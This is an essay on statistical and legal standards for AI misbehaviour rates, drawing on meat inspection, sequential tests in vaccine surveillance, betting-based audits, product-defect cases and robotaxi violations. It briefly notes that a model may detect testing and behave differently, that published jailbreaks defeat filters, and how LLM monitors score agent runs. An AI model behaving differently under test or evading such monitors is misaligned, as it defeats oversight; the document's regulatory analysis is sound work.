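A food batch is a finite set of products made "under practically identical circumstances", as the 2005 EU regulation puts it. The inspector can hold it until the results arrive and destroy it if it fails. A model has no such batches, because its outputs don't exist until users ask for them. The nearest equivalent is a deployment with fixed weights, prompts and tools, and any change to these in effect starts a new batch. Even without a change, users may begin to ask for different things. The process criteria for slaughterhouses therefore suit AI systems better than the batch criteria do, and they require continued testing after release.

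Hostile users are a bigger difference between food and AI systems. A shopper who finds one contaminated packet can't use it to contaminate the rest, but a user who finds a prompt that defeats a filter can repeat it and publish it. If one request in 20,000 always defeats the filter and the others never do, the deployment is at half the legal limit and passes the test with *c* = 4 about 44% of the time. Once the prompt reaches a public forum, the measured rate is a very poor guide to how often the filter will fail. Testing therefore has to include deliberate attacks as well as random sampling, and the regulator should judge the two sets of results separately, because skilled attackers don't choose their prompts at random.

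Unlike meat, an AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In meat testing, that risk comes from people, such as a plant manager who might clean more carefully during a test period.

The last difference is that the worst case could be much larger for AI agents. One contaminated hamburger can kill, but the harm is limited to people who eat the meat or catch the infection from them, and a recall can remove the rest of the lot. One successful attack by an AI agent on a power grid could harm millions of people before a second event occurred. A clean sample of 100,000 runs can't rule out a rate of one in 50,000, which would mean 200 events a day at ten million runs a day. For acts of this kind, a regulator would have to block the action, as the Athens participants proposed for critical infrastructure, and use sampling only to check that the block works.

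## Monitoring a rate limit over time: sequential tests and vaccine surveillance

A meat inspector takes a fixed number of samples and decides once, but an AI service keeps running after its test. An authority will therefore want to check the service's record every week and act as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If it keeps repeating a fixed-sample test, it will eventually find a compliant provider in breach. With a *sequential test*, the authority can update the result as data arrive and stop at any time without losing the error guarantee. US health researchers have monitored new vaccines this way since 2005, and they treat a positive result as a reason to investigate.

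### Why repeated checks produce false findings

Suppose a service's behaviour rate is exactly at the legal limit, and an authority tests it every week with a 5% risk of a false finding each time. The overall risk grows with each test because the authority stops only when it finds a breach. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives the overall risk for repeated tests on accumulating data as 14% after five tests, 19% after ten, 32% after 50 and 53% after 1,000. A year of weekly tests would therefore wrongly find about a third of such services in breach. Pocock's figures are for trials comparing two treatments, but he says that broadly similar results hold for other data.

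The risk of a false finding grows more slowly than it would with independent tests, because each new test reuses the old data. Ten independent tests would give a risk of 40%. The risk still grows with every test, and a false finding is certain if testing continues indefinitely.

Pocock fixes the number of tests in advance and makes each one stricter. With ten tests, each needs a significance level of about 1% to keep the overall risk at 5%. This works for a committee that meets twice a year, but an authority that has planned ten tests can't add an eleventh when a newspaper reports a scandal. People also tend to look at their results without a plan. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 teams had analysed their results before the end, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

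### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows a check after every observation. It compares two rates chosen in advance. Suppose a law tolerates a prohibited behaviour in one run in 100,000, and the authority regards three in 100,000 as unacceptable. Each event is three times as likely at the unacceptable rate, so it multiplies the evidence for a breach by three. Each clean run is slightly less likely at that rate and multiplies the evidence by about 0.99998. Taking logarithms gives a score for *k* events in *n* runs:

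score = *k* ln 3 − 0.00002*n*

The authority finds a breach if the score rises to 2.94, clears the system if it falls to −2.94, and otherwise keeps monitoring. The boundaries follow from the error risks, here 5% each. A score of 2.94 means the record is 19 times as likely at the unacceptable rate as at the tolerated one. If the test catches 95% of systems at the unacceptable rate, it can therefore find a breach in at most 95%/19, or 5%, of those at the tolerated rate. The same argument in reverse gives the lower boundary.

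| Events so far | Breach finding if they occur within | System cleared after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 147,000 runs |
| 1 | never | 202,000 runs |
| 2 | never | 257,000 runs |
| 3 | 17,600 runs | 312,000 runs |
| 5 | 127,000 runs | 422,000 runs |
| 10 | 402,000 runs | 697,000 runs |

One or two events are never enough for a breach finding, because two raise the score by only 2.2. Three are enough only if they come within the first 17,600 runs. Each event postpones clearance by about 55,000 runs.

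The main benefit of Wald's test is speed. It takes about 300,000 runs on average for a system at the tolerated rate and 230,000 for one at the unacceptable rate, while a fixed-sample test with the same error risks needs about 524,000. The provider with ten million runs a day would have a verdict within an hour, provided people could read the flagged transcripts that fast.

A system that the test clears may still exceed the tolerated rate. The test clears a system with two events per 100,000 runs, twice the tolerated rate, about 40% of the time, because its two error guarantees apply only at the two chosen rates. A developer who had to prove a rate below one per 100,000 would need a different test, because even 147,000 runs without an event only support an upper limit of about two per 100,000.

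### How vaccine researchers changed the test

The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs with US health plans, links the vaccination and medical records of more than nine million of the plans' members. Its researchers first used Wald's test for weekly monitoring, but Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that they got opposite results for one new vaccine depending on whether they tested for a 20% increase in risk or a doubling.

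Wald's test only compares how well two chosen rates fit the data. If a vaccine raises a risk by 20%, the data will favour "20% higher" over "no increase", but they will also favour "no increase" over "doubled". The AI example has the same weakness. If the authority had chosen ten per 100,000 as the unacceptable rate, it would have cleared a system with a rate of three per 100,000 about three times in four. A developer that could influence this choice would argue for a high figure, which would sound strict but make mediocre systems more likely to be cleared.

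Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, replaced the fixed alternative with whichever rate fits the data best. In this *maximised* test, the researchers compare the observed number of events *k* with the number *m* expected at the tolerated rate. For rare events, the score is

*m* − *k* + *k* ln(*k*/*m*)

when *k* is larger than *m*, and zero otherwise. Because the best-fitting rate always flatters the case for a problem, the threshold has to be higher. Researchers calculate it before they start, as *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, from the tolerated error risk and the planned length of the surveillance.

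For the AI limit of one per 100,000, with surveillance planned for a million runs, the threshold is about 3.47. Three events now produce a signal if they come within 39,600 runs, two if they come within 13,900, and even one if it comes within the first 1,200. An authority that doesn't want to act on a single event loses little by waiting for more. Kulldorff and Silva found in *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* that requiring a minimum number of events can make the test both more powerful and faster on average. Ignoring very early signals leaves more of the permitted error risk for later, which allows a lower threshold.

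### What happens after a signal

In 2007, the Datalink began weekly checks on MMRV, a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* (Klein and Fireman, 2010) reports a signal after about 43,000 doses. Seizures with fever seemed about twice as common seven to ten days after MMRV as after separate MMR and chickenpox vaccines. At the rates the full study later found, 43,000 doses of MMRV would be followed by about 37 seizures in those four days, compared with 19 after the separate vaccines.

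The researchers reported their findings to the CDC's vaccine advisers in February 2008, and the advisers withdrew their preference for the combined vaccine but did not yet recommend against it. The follow-up study then compared 83,107 children who had received MMRV with 376,354 who had received separate vaccines, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers also checked the seizures against medical charts. The risk of seizure was 1.98 times as high after MMRV (95% interval 1.43 to 2.73), or one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses. The CDC later recommended separate vaccines for the first dose in children under four, unless the parents preferred the combination.

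Another signal appeared in late 2022, when weekly checks linked Pfizer's updated COVID-19 vaccine to strokes in people aged 65 and over. It weakened over the following weeks, and *Ischemic Stroke After Bivalent COVID-19 Vaccination* (Xu, Sy and colleagues, 2024) found no increase in the first 21 days after vaccination among members of a large Californian health plan. The risk was 0.90 times the usual one, with an interval from 0.73 to 1.12. Subgroup analyses over 42 days did find a doubled risk in people under 65 who had received a flu vaccine on the same day. But a review of the 37 medical records confirmed only 24 of the strokes, and the corrected interval included no increase.

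An authority that treated every signal as a breach finding would have been right about MMRV and probably wrong about the strokes. Sequential tests control only errors from chance, not errors from incorrect diagnoses or unfair comparisons. In an AI case, people would have to read the flagged transcripts, check that the grader and the mix of requests had not changed, and then estimate the rate from fresh runs. The runs that triggered the signal are likely to exaggerate the rate because the authority stopped when the count was high.

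The advisers' first step in 2008 is a good model for what to do between a signal and the end of the investigation, because it was mild and easy to reverse. An AI authority could similarly ask for a stricter filter and leave any fine until the investigation ends. Under a safeguards rule, the signal would also establish the date when the provider learned it might have a problem.

### Bets that remain valid whenever they stop

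Vaccine researchers have to plan the length of their surveillance in advance. A newer approach removes even that requirement by treating a test as a series of bets. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an *e-value* as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and can't go into debt. If the provider complies, the bettor's expected wealth never exceeds 1, whatever her strategy, so large winnings are evidence of a breach.

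The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. If *Mₜ* is the bettor's wealth at time *t* and the hypothesis is true, then

P(*Mₜ* ≥ 1/*α* at any time) ≤ *α*

When the provider is compliant and *α* is 5%, the bettor's wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, even if she plays forever. Suppose she stops as soon as she has 20. Her average wealth when she stops can't be more than 1, because no strategy makes money on average in a fair game. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be more than 1.

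Wald's test is a bet of this kind. In the AI example, the bettor's wealth is 3ᵏ × *e*^(−0.00002*n*), so it triples with each event and shrinks by 0.002% with each clean run. An authority that only wants to find breaches can drop the lower boundary, monitor indefinitely, and find a breach if the wealth ever reaches 20.

Betting also helps when it is hard to choose one alternative rate. A weighted average of e-values is still a valid e-value, as *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) notes, so the authority can put half its stake on three per 100,000 and half on ten. If two events occur in the first 10,000 runs, the first half grows 7.4-fold and the second 41-fold. The average is 24, which is enough for a finding, and the bet on three per 100,000 alone would not have been. But if the rate really is three per 100,000, a half-stake on it needs about 53,000 more runs on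 average to reach 20 than a full stake would. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) warns that a bet tuned to an effect much larger or smaller than the true one may have very little power.

A *confidence sequence* does the same for estimates. It contains every rate that a bettor has not yet ruled out by winning 20 times her stake against it. Its intervals have a 95% chance of containing the true rate at all sample sizes simultaneously, so they are wider than ordinary intervals, which have that chance only at a sample size fixed beforehand. For 100 events in ten million runs, the ordinary interval is 8.1 to 12.2 per million. A confidence sequence whose bets are spread over possible rates in an exponential distribution with a mean of ten per million gives 7.1 to 13.6.

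Courts and regulators may find this method unfamiliar. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* suggests converting the result to a *p*-value by dividing 1 by the highest wealth reached. A bettor whose wealth peaked at 50 would report a *p*-value of 0.02, and she could report it at any time.

### Audits of AI systems by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied the method to software that makes predictions about people, such as whether they will repay a loan. Their auditor bets that the average prediction differs between two groups. In each round, she takes the difference between a prediction for one group and a prediction for the other, and multiplies her wealth by 1 + *λ* × (difference). She must choose *λ*, the size and direction of the bet, before seeing the predictions. If the two averages are equal, the multiplier averages 1.

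The team compared betting with repeated fixed-sample tests on credit, census and insurance data. Without a correction for repetition, the fixed-sample tests were occasionally faster but produced far too many false findings. With a correction, they were usually slower than betting. In one experiment, the team replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. Betting kept its guarantee, but even the corrected fixed-sample tests sometimes exceeded their permitted error risk.

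Later work lets the auditor choose where to look as well as when to stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) tests the hypothesis that a system performs well enough on every group of inputs that makes up at least 5% of the total. The auditor can move from group to group as she learns, because a fair game stays fair if she bases each bet only on past results. The paper applies this method to a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The required level of agreement with human readers was 83%. The model reached 88% overall, but its agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't given the categories learned to concentrate on those where the model did badly.

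Zhou and colleagues reached some conclusions with as few as 20 observations. This is plausible for such large failures, because a bettor who knew the worst category from the start would need about 17 observations on average to reach a wealth of 20. Testing a limit of one in 100,000 would take more observations, because nearly every one is a clean run that provides almost no evidence. Targeted auditing is faster only if the auditor can find requests on which the system often fails.

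A passed audit is harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can meaningfully confirm that an auditor's strategy has failed to find a weak group until she has used up a budget fixed in advance. Even then, the result shows only that this auditor did not find one. In their simulations, weak auditors often passed systems that had real failures, so a developer who may choose its own auditor has an incentive to choose a weak one.

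The same mathematics can be used to decide when to stop a single run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a 2025 method in which a second model scores each step of an agent's work. The monitor multiplies together the evidence from each step that the run is heading for failure, and raises an alarm when the product reaches 1/*α*. In practice, the developer has to estimate from past runs how the scores behave, which weakens the guarantee. Such a monitor would be useful evidence that safeguards are adequate, but it doesn't measure how often the deployment commits prohibited acts.

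### Updates, drifting use and missing reports

Providers update their models often, and a new version may have a different behaviour rate. If the authority restarts the count with each version, it has to divide its error risk among the versions. A provider that releases 52 versions a year, each exactly at the limit, would face up to a 93% chance of at least one false finding if each version had its own 5% risk. To limit the total risk to 5%, the authority can allow only about 0.1% per version. The bettor then needs a wealth of about 1,040, which takes at least seven events instead of three.

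Providers also benefit from frequent updates if the test restarts with each version. Suppose a small provider has a thousand runs a day, releases a new version every 50 days, and always has a rate of three per 100,000 runs. Each version completes 50,000 runs and has only about a 7% chance of reaching the upper boundary of Wald's test, so the provider could stay in breach for years before a finding.

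The authority can instead carry the bettor's wealth over from one version to the next. It then tests the claim that every version complied, and a finding shows that at least one didn't, but not which. But a long good record uses up the stake. After a million runs with ten events, which is exactly the legal limit, the wealth is about 0.0001. If the next version has a rate of three per 100,000, the wealth will take about 700,000 runs on average just to get back to 1. Zhou and colleagues deal with late failures by dividing the stake among many possible starting points, so that some of it is left when a failure begins. A short breach can still go undetected. Chugg and colleagues guarantee detection only if a difference persists, and they think that requiring the test to catch every temporary difference would be too demanding.

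The breach rate depends on what users ask for as well as on the model, so a change in requests can look like a worse model. Vaccine researchers had a similar problem when they compared an old whooping cough vaccine with a newer one known to cause fewer seizures. Recorded seizures had been rising over the years, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data, so the newer vaccine at first seemed to cause more. The expected result appeared only after the researchers corrected for the trend. An AI authority could also test the model on a fixed, secret set of requests. If the breach rate rose only in live traffic, that would point to the users or the grader, while a rise in both live traffic and the test set would point to the model, provided the grader had not changed.

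Missing reports favour the provider. If the authority learns of only half the events, a system with a true rate of three per 100,000 appears to have a rate of 1.5, and it passes Wald's test about three times in four. Vaccine researchers avoid this problem by searching medical records themselves. The US also has a voluntary reporting system, but it misses many events and doesn't show how many people received the vaccine. In 2005, it received a small cluster of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink showed no increase among its members, and vaccinations continued while researchers planned a larger study. Public reports of AI misbehaviour have the same limits, and an authority would need the provider's logs to make a similar check.

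Late reports are also a problem because, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out, the usual sequential methods assume that data from earlier tests never change. A service with ten million runs a day completes 147,000 in 21 minutes, long before anyone has complained. The authority should therefore count a run as clean only after a waiting period, and it needs a rule for transcripts that reviewers relabel later.

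### A developer who chooses when to stop

A developer that has to prove compliance could exploit a fixed-sample test by choosing when it starts. By the rule of three, 300,000 runs without an event support the claim that the rate is no higher than one per 100,000. A system exactly at that limit has only a 5% chance of completing that many without an event. But if the developer may restart the count after every event, the same system will reach 300,000 event-free runs in a row after 1.9 million runs on average, which takes less than five hours at ten million runs a day.

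Betting removes the advantage if the developer has to keep playing with the same stake. The hypothesis is now that the rate is at or above the limit, and the developer bets against it. If the developer bets everything on a rate of zero, its wealth grows by 0.001% with each clean run and reaches 20 after 300,000, but a single event leaves it with nothing. If it bets more cautiously on a rate of a third of the limit, reaching 20 takes 449,000 clean runs. Each event then divides its wealth by three, which takes another 165,000 clean runs to make up, so a developer with a good system can recover from bad luck.

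The guarantee holds no matter when the test stops, but it fails if a developer runs several tests in secret and submits the best one. Unlimited retests of a fixed sample create the same problem. To prevent this, an authority would have to make developers register each test before it begins, and would have to count unfinished tests at their current value.

A provider facing a breach finding can also cut off the data by withdrawing its model just before the bettor's wealth reaches 20. Chugg and colleagues offer a way to reach a verdict from an unfinished test with one random draw at the end. If the wealth were 10, the authority would find a breach with 50% probability, and the overall risk of a false finding would still be at most 5%. The mathematics is sound, but it is hard to imagine a court deciding a case by random draw. An authority would do better to keep the logs and continue the test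 on them, since withdrawing a model doesn't erase its completed runs.

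## Wheels and pacemakers: when a failure rate makes a product defective

A sequential test can't start until someone has chosen a tolerated rate. Product law often has no such number, because statutes use the word "defective" and leave courts to decide how many failures make a product defective. In an American case about truck wheels and a European one about pacemakers, judges accepted that failures in well under 1% of units can make a whole product line defective. They set no numerical limit and instead considered how dangerous a failure is and how often comparable products fail.

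### The truck wheels

From 1960 to 1965, General Motors (GM) offered an optional three-piece wheel on some pickup trucks, and fitted about 810,000 to roughly 200,000 trucks. Some of the wheels broke suddenly. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader reported an accident to the federal road safety agency in 1968, and GM found 53 failures in its records. GM blamed owners who had overloaded their trucks, often with camper bodies, and in 1969 it offered free replacements for trucks with campers or other special bodies. The agency then found 98 failures on ordinary trucks. In November 1970 it ordered GM to notify all owners who still had the wheels that the wheels were defective, and sued when GM refused.

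The government submitted sworn statements from 160 owners, who reported 436 wheel failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures by contacting every owner who had complained. That would be about one failure for every 540 wheels.

In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as the Wheels case, the D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation", which includes some misuse but excludes ordinary wear. The court rejected the trial judge's ruling that a large number of failures proves a defect, whatever caused them. It also rejected GM's argument that only failures on trucks within the specified load limits should count.

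The 436 failures came from 160 owners, an average of 2.7 each. If each wheel had failed independently at the projected rate, fewer than one affected truck in 300 would have had more than one failure. Failures on the same truck therefore probably shared a cause. Overloading, which GM blamed, would explain this, but so would a bad batch of wheels. Owners with several failures may also have been more likely to complain.

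### How many failures are significant?

Neither side argued that a single failure was enough to make a product defective. The Act the government sued under protects the public against "unreasonable" risk, and its sponsors chose that word so that regulators would weigh safety against cost. The judges concluded that manufacturers don't have to make parts that never fail.

A footnote defines a significant number as one that is not *de minimis*, meaning too small to matter. Under this definition, courts should consider the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts, and how important the part is to the vehicle's safe operation. The number will not normally be a substantial percentage of production. A few failures, which would be trivial in a radio, can therefore be significant in a wheel.

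The footnote gives no minimum, and the judges didn't need one because GM had never denied that a significant number of wheels had failed. The case therefore doesn't settle whether the 53 failures in GM's records would have been enough. Later judges kept the formula without adding a minimum. The D.D.C.'s *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), a trial court ruling about another GM model, repeats it. The D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988) relies on the Wheels case for the meaning of "defect".

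A low threshold is easier to accept when the consequence is mild. GM had to warn its customers. The trial judge imposed a $100,000 penalty only because GM refused to send the warnings, and the D.C. Circuit later set that order aside and sent it back to him in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1975). Since 1974 manufacturers have also had to repair safety defects at their own expense, and this duty now covers recalls of driverless cars. An AI authority could similarly order a provider to repair a model after a modest number of events, and fine only a provider that refused.

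As with AI runs, how rare a failure sounds depends on the unit. The rate of one failure in 540 wheels covers years of driving. If each wheel had travelled 50,000 miles, that would have been one failure per 27 million wheel-miles.

### Misuse that a manufacturer should expect

The D.C. Circuit distinguished ordinary abuse, which a manufacturer can reasonably foresee, from gross abuse, which it can't. Some overloading is ordinary abuse, but loading one of these trucks to 12,000 pounds would be gross abuse, even though a handful of owners might do it.

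The government doesn't have to show how each owner used the truck. Once it proves a significant number of failures that wear can't explain, the court presumes they happened in normal use or under ordinary abuse, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. The meat inspectors in the Supreme Beef case had no such presumption about where the Salmonella came from.

GM still won the right to a trial, because some of the government's witnesses had badly overloaded their trucks. One described a total weight of 9,700 pounds. This defence doesn't always get a manufacturer a trial. According to a partial dissent in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1977 case about a steering part, the majority thought the government should have won without one.

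GM's statements to its customers partly determined what it should have foreseen. A plate on each truck gave a maximum loaded weight of 7,500 pounds, although the true limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. More than 40 of the 160 owners had believed the plate's figure. A Chevrolet brochure showed one of the trucks carrying a camper and towing a motorboat.

The same reasoning would work well for AI. A company that advertises an agent for unattended overnight work can't call it abuse when customers leave it unattended. Rewording a refused request is like overloading a truck a little, while using a jailbreak that takes weeks of computation to find is closer to the 12,000-pound load.

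The judges added that a part could be defective in police cars but not in family cars, because police officers drive differently. By analogy, the same model could be defective in a homework service for children but acceptable in a chemistry laboratory.

### The pacemakers

In July 2005 the American manufacturer Guidant (2005) warned doctors that a seal in some of its pacemakers could slowly degrade and let moisture in. The pacemaker might then stop working without warning. Guidant had identified 69 suspected failures, 52 of them confirmed, among 78,000 devices. About 28,000 were still in patients, and no test could predict which of them would fail. Guidant advised doctors to consider replacing the devices of patients who depended on them.

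A German health insurer paid for two such replacements and sought compensation. Nobody had examined the removed pacemakers, and they no longer existed, so the insurer couldn't prove that either had a faulty seal. A related case concerned an implanted defibrillator with a magnetic switch that could stick and prevent a life-saving shock.

Germany's highest civil court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether a medical device can be defective merely because others in its group fail unusually often. In March 2015, in the joined cases known as *Boston Scientific*, the Court answered that it can. Courthouse News reports that if such devices in the same group or series have a potential defect, judges may classify all of them as defective without proof that the individual unit is faulty. The Court reasoned that patients with these devices are especially vulnerable and that a failure can do them unusually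 severe harm.

The numbers behind both cases are small.

| Record | Failures | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, owners' sworn statements | 436 of 810,000 | 0.05% |
| Wheels, statistician's projection | 1,503 of 810,000 | 0.19% |
| Pacemakers, suspected failures by July 2005 | 69 of 78,000 | 0.09% |
| Pacemakers, forecast of July 2005 | 48 to 143 of 28,000 | 0.17% to 0.51% |
| Pacemakers, forecast of January 2006 | not stated as a count | 0.31% to 0.88% |

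The seals degraded with age, so the forecasts exceed the share of devices that had already failed. Guidant had no reports of failures in the first 44 months of use. A short test of new devices would have missed the problem, however many the company tested.

At the rates in the first forecast, surgeons would have had to replace between about 200 and 600 pacemakers to prevent one failure. The Court nevertheless held that the manufacturer must pay for replacement operations that are necessary to remove the defect. For the defibrillators, it left the German judges to decide whether switching off the magnetic function was enough. The provider of an online AI service can update every copy remotely, so it has less excuse than a pacemaker manufacturer for leaving a rare failure in place.

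### How far the pacemaker ruling reaches

Companies worried that the ruling would apply to ordinary goods. In *European Court Ruling On Product Liability For Defective Medical Devices* (2015), the law firm Hunton & Williams asks whether a 1% chance of inaccurate readings would make every thermostat in a line defective, and objects that the pacemakers had a more than 99% chance of working properly. In *Defective Products* (2015), the barrister West reads the ruling as applying only to products with special functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. His reading fits the Court's reasons better, since they all concern the patients' dependence on the device. But Lonardo, a legal commentator, points out that the Court never explained what "abnormal" means.

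West's reading would cover an agent that controls a hospital's drug pumps but not a chatbot that invents film reviews. A general-purpose assistant is harder to place, because most of its users are in no danger but a few may ask it for help in a medical emergency.

The objection about the 99% also leaves out how reliable other pacemakers were. In the final German judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof's *Produkthaftung im Bereich der Medizintechnik* (2015), the judges relied on an expert who put the risk of failure at 17 to 20 times the usual level for pacemakers. If that ratio applies to Guidant's first forecast, the usual rate was about 0.01% to 0.03%, and patients could reasonably expect a rate close to that.

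A large difference like this is much easier to prove than a small one. Suppose comparable AI models produce a dangerous reply on average once in a million runs, and an authority treats four or more such replies in a million runs as proof that a model is worse. It would wrongly judge a typical model to be worse 2% of the time. It would almost always catch a model with 17 times the usual rate, but would catch one with twice the usual rate only 14% of the time.

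Comparing a product with its competitors also has the weakness of the American Salmonella limits, because a bad product looks normal if the whole industry is equally bad. The comparison requires data on those competitors too. In 2023 the Bundesgerichtshof ruled for the manufacturer in a case about the risk of a hip implant breaking (Voigt 2024, *(Medizin-)Produkthaftung zwischen traditionellem und extensivem Produktfehlerbegriff*). An expert had found the data wholly inadequate to show whether the part broke more often than competitors' versions. AI providers don't usually publish their behaviour rates, so a claimant would face the same problem.

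### Is a rare bad output a manufacturing defect or a design defect?

American product law distinguishes a *manufacturing defect*, where one unit departs from its intended design, from a *design defect*, where every unit follows the design but the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturer is generally liable for harm from a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Calling a bad output a manufacturing defect therefore leads to something like an act rule, and calling it a design defect to something like a safeguards rule.

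The argument for a design defect is that every copy of the model is the same. The run that gives a user the chlorine recipe uses the same weights as the 999,999 runs that don't, and the software has drawn an unlikely token, as it was designed to do. An engineer inspecting that copy would find nothing unusual. Any repair, such as a better filter or more training, would apply to every copy. A claimant would have to show that the repair was feasible, and the best evidence would be the behaviour rate with and without it.

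In the argument for a manufacturing defect, the reply is the product and the deployment is the factory. A bottling company may know that one bottle in a million contains a splinter of glass, but the splinter is not part of the bottle's design. Likewise, if a provider publishes a rule that its assistant refuses to give the recipe, a reply containing it departs from what the provider intended. The person who breathes the gas has received only that reply and gains nothing from the other 999,999 replies.

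The bottling comparison is weaker than it looks, because glass gets into a bottle through a fault on the line, whereas nothing malfunctions in the bad run. The design view is better for an authority deciding whether a model may stay on the market, but the manufacturing view is more persuasive when a court has to compensate someone for a single harmful reply. AI services can also have ordinary manufacturing defects, as when one server in a thousand starts without its filter and so departs from the design.

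Identical weights also make the most disputed step in the pacemaker ruling, judging each device by its group, much easier to apply to AI systems. Only some of the pacemakers would fail, so this step meant calling some sound devices defective. Copies of a model with the same prompts and settings share one behaviour rate, so the only remaining question is whether that rate is too high.

Neither court had to choose between the two categories. The D.C. Circuit held that a part's performance record alone can establish a defect, without any finding about engineering or manufacturing. The Bundesgerichtshof said the kind of defect the pacemakers had made no difference to the outcome.

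### Software under the new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 law that the judges applied to the pacemakers. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 13, courts should treat developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as the legal information service DataGuidance notes.

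A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and any ability the product has to keep learning after release. The directive sets no failure rate. It gives compensation only for actual damage to people, their property or their data, so a single harmful reply can support a claim, but prohibited replies that hurt nobody can't, however many there are. Companies can't claim under it for their own losses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

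The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But a court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

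Suppose someone asks an assistant how to clean a bathroom, follows its advice to mix two products, and breathes chlorine gas. A court could well call this an obvious malfunction, in which case a single reply would shift the burden of proof to the provider. The provider might produce tests showing that such replies occur once in a million runs, but the user was arguably entitled to expect that cleaning advice would never poison them. A user who got the instructions with a jailbreak would have a weaker case, and the court could reduce the compensation because of the user's own fault.

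If legislators made a limit on the failure rate a mandatory safety requirement, a claimant who showed that the model exceeded it could rely on the presumption of a defect. A provider whose model stayed within the limit could still lose, because an obvious malfunction is a separate ground for presuming a defect.

Claimants who have made their claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, which could give them the logs they need to measure a failure rate. The court must protect trade secrets, and it can only order a company to disclose evidence the company has. A company that keeps no logs would have none to disclose, so the directive does little to encourage record-keeping unless another law requires it.

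Manufacturers of ordinary goods can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The European Union removed this defence for software under the manufacturer's control when the defect comes from the software itself, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety. A provider that learns of a dangerous prompt and leaves it working therefore can't rely on the model's good record at launch.

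Providers may still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may exclude this defence. The defence failed in the pacemaker case because the expert said the seals in the affected batches did not meet the safety standards of 1999. It would also fail if an AI provider had itself forecast the behaviour.

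## Traffic violations by driverless cars

Driverless cars are AI systems in daily use on public roads, and American regulators respond to both their single and repeated violations. The longest-running case concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, whose cars kept passing stopped school buses in Texas while the company claimed a better safety record than human drivers. A single violation prompted an investigation, and regulators took stronger measures when the same kind of failure happened again after a repair, even though Waymo's overall crash rate was falling.

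### California's notices

Until July 2026, police in California couldn't ticket a driverless car, because a citation for a moving violation had to go to a licensed person. When officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo over an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only contact the company. A state law, AB 1777, closed this gap by creating the *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance*. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* (2025), Phil Ting, who wrote the bill, wanted to treat the cars "as if there was a real person behind the wheel".

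However, the notice goes to the manufacturer. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles says in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026) that the manufacturer is "responsible for correcting the behavior". Unlike a ticketed person, who can drive more carefully, a robotaxi depends on the company to change its software.

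The California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure. An officer who sees an alleged violation leaves a notice of noncompliance with the car's registration papers, gives it to a representative of the manufacturer or sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car was a danger to others. A manufacturer that forwards a notice late can lose its permit. The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer has to fix. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026).

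One violation is therefore enough for a notice, but the serious sanction depends on whether the company can correct the behaviour. This combines an act rule for reporting with a safeguards rule for punishment. The DMV's memo does not specify how many notices lead to a sanction. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher quoted in Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026), thinks a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company. In his view, the notices matter because a record of violations lets the DMV act on patterns.

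San Francisco's parking tickets support his point about fines. Gazetteer SF counted more than 8,300 tickets issued to Waymo between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, totaling $957,008, or about $115 each. The weekly average rose from 11 in 2024 to 106. A larger fleet explains some of the increase, but the fines didn't prevent it.

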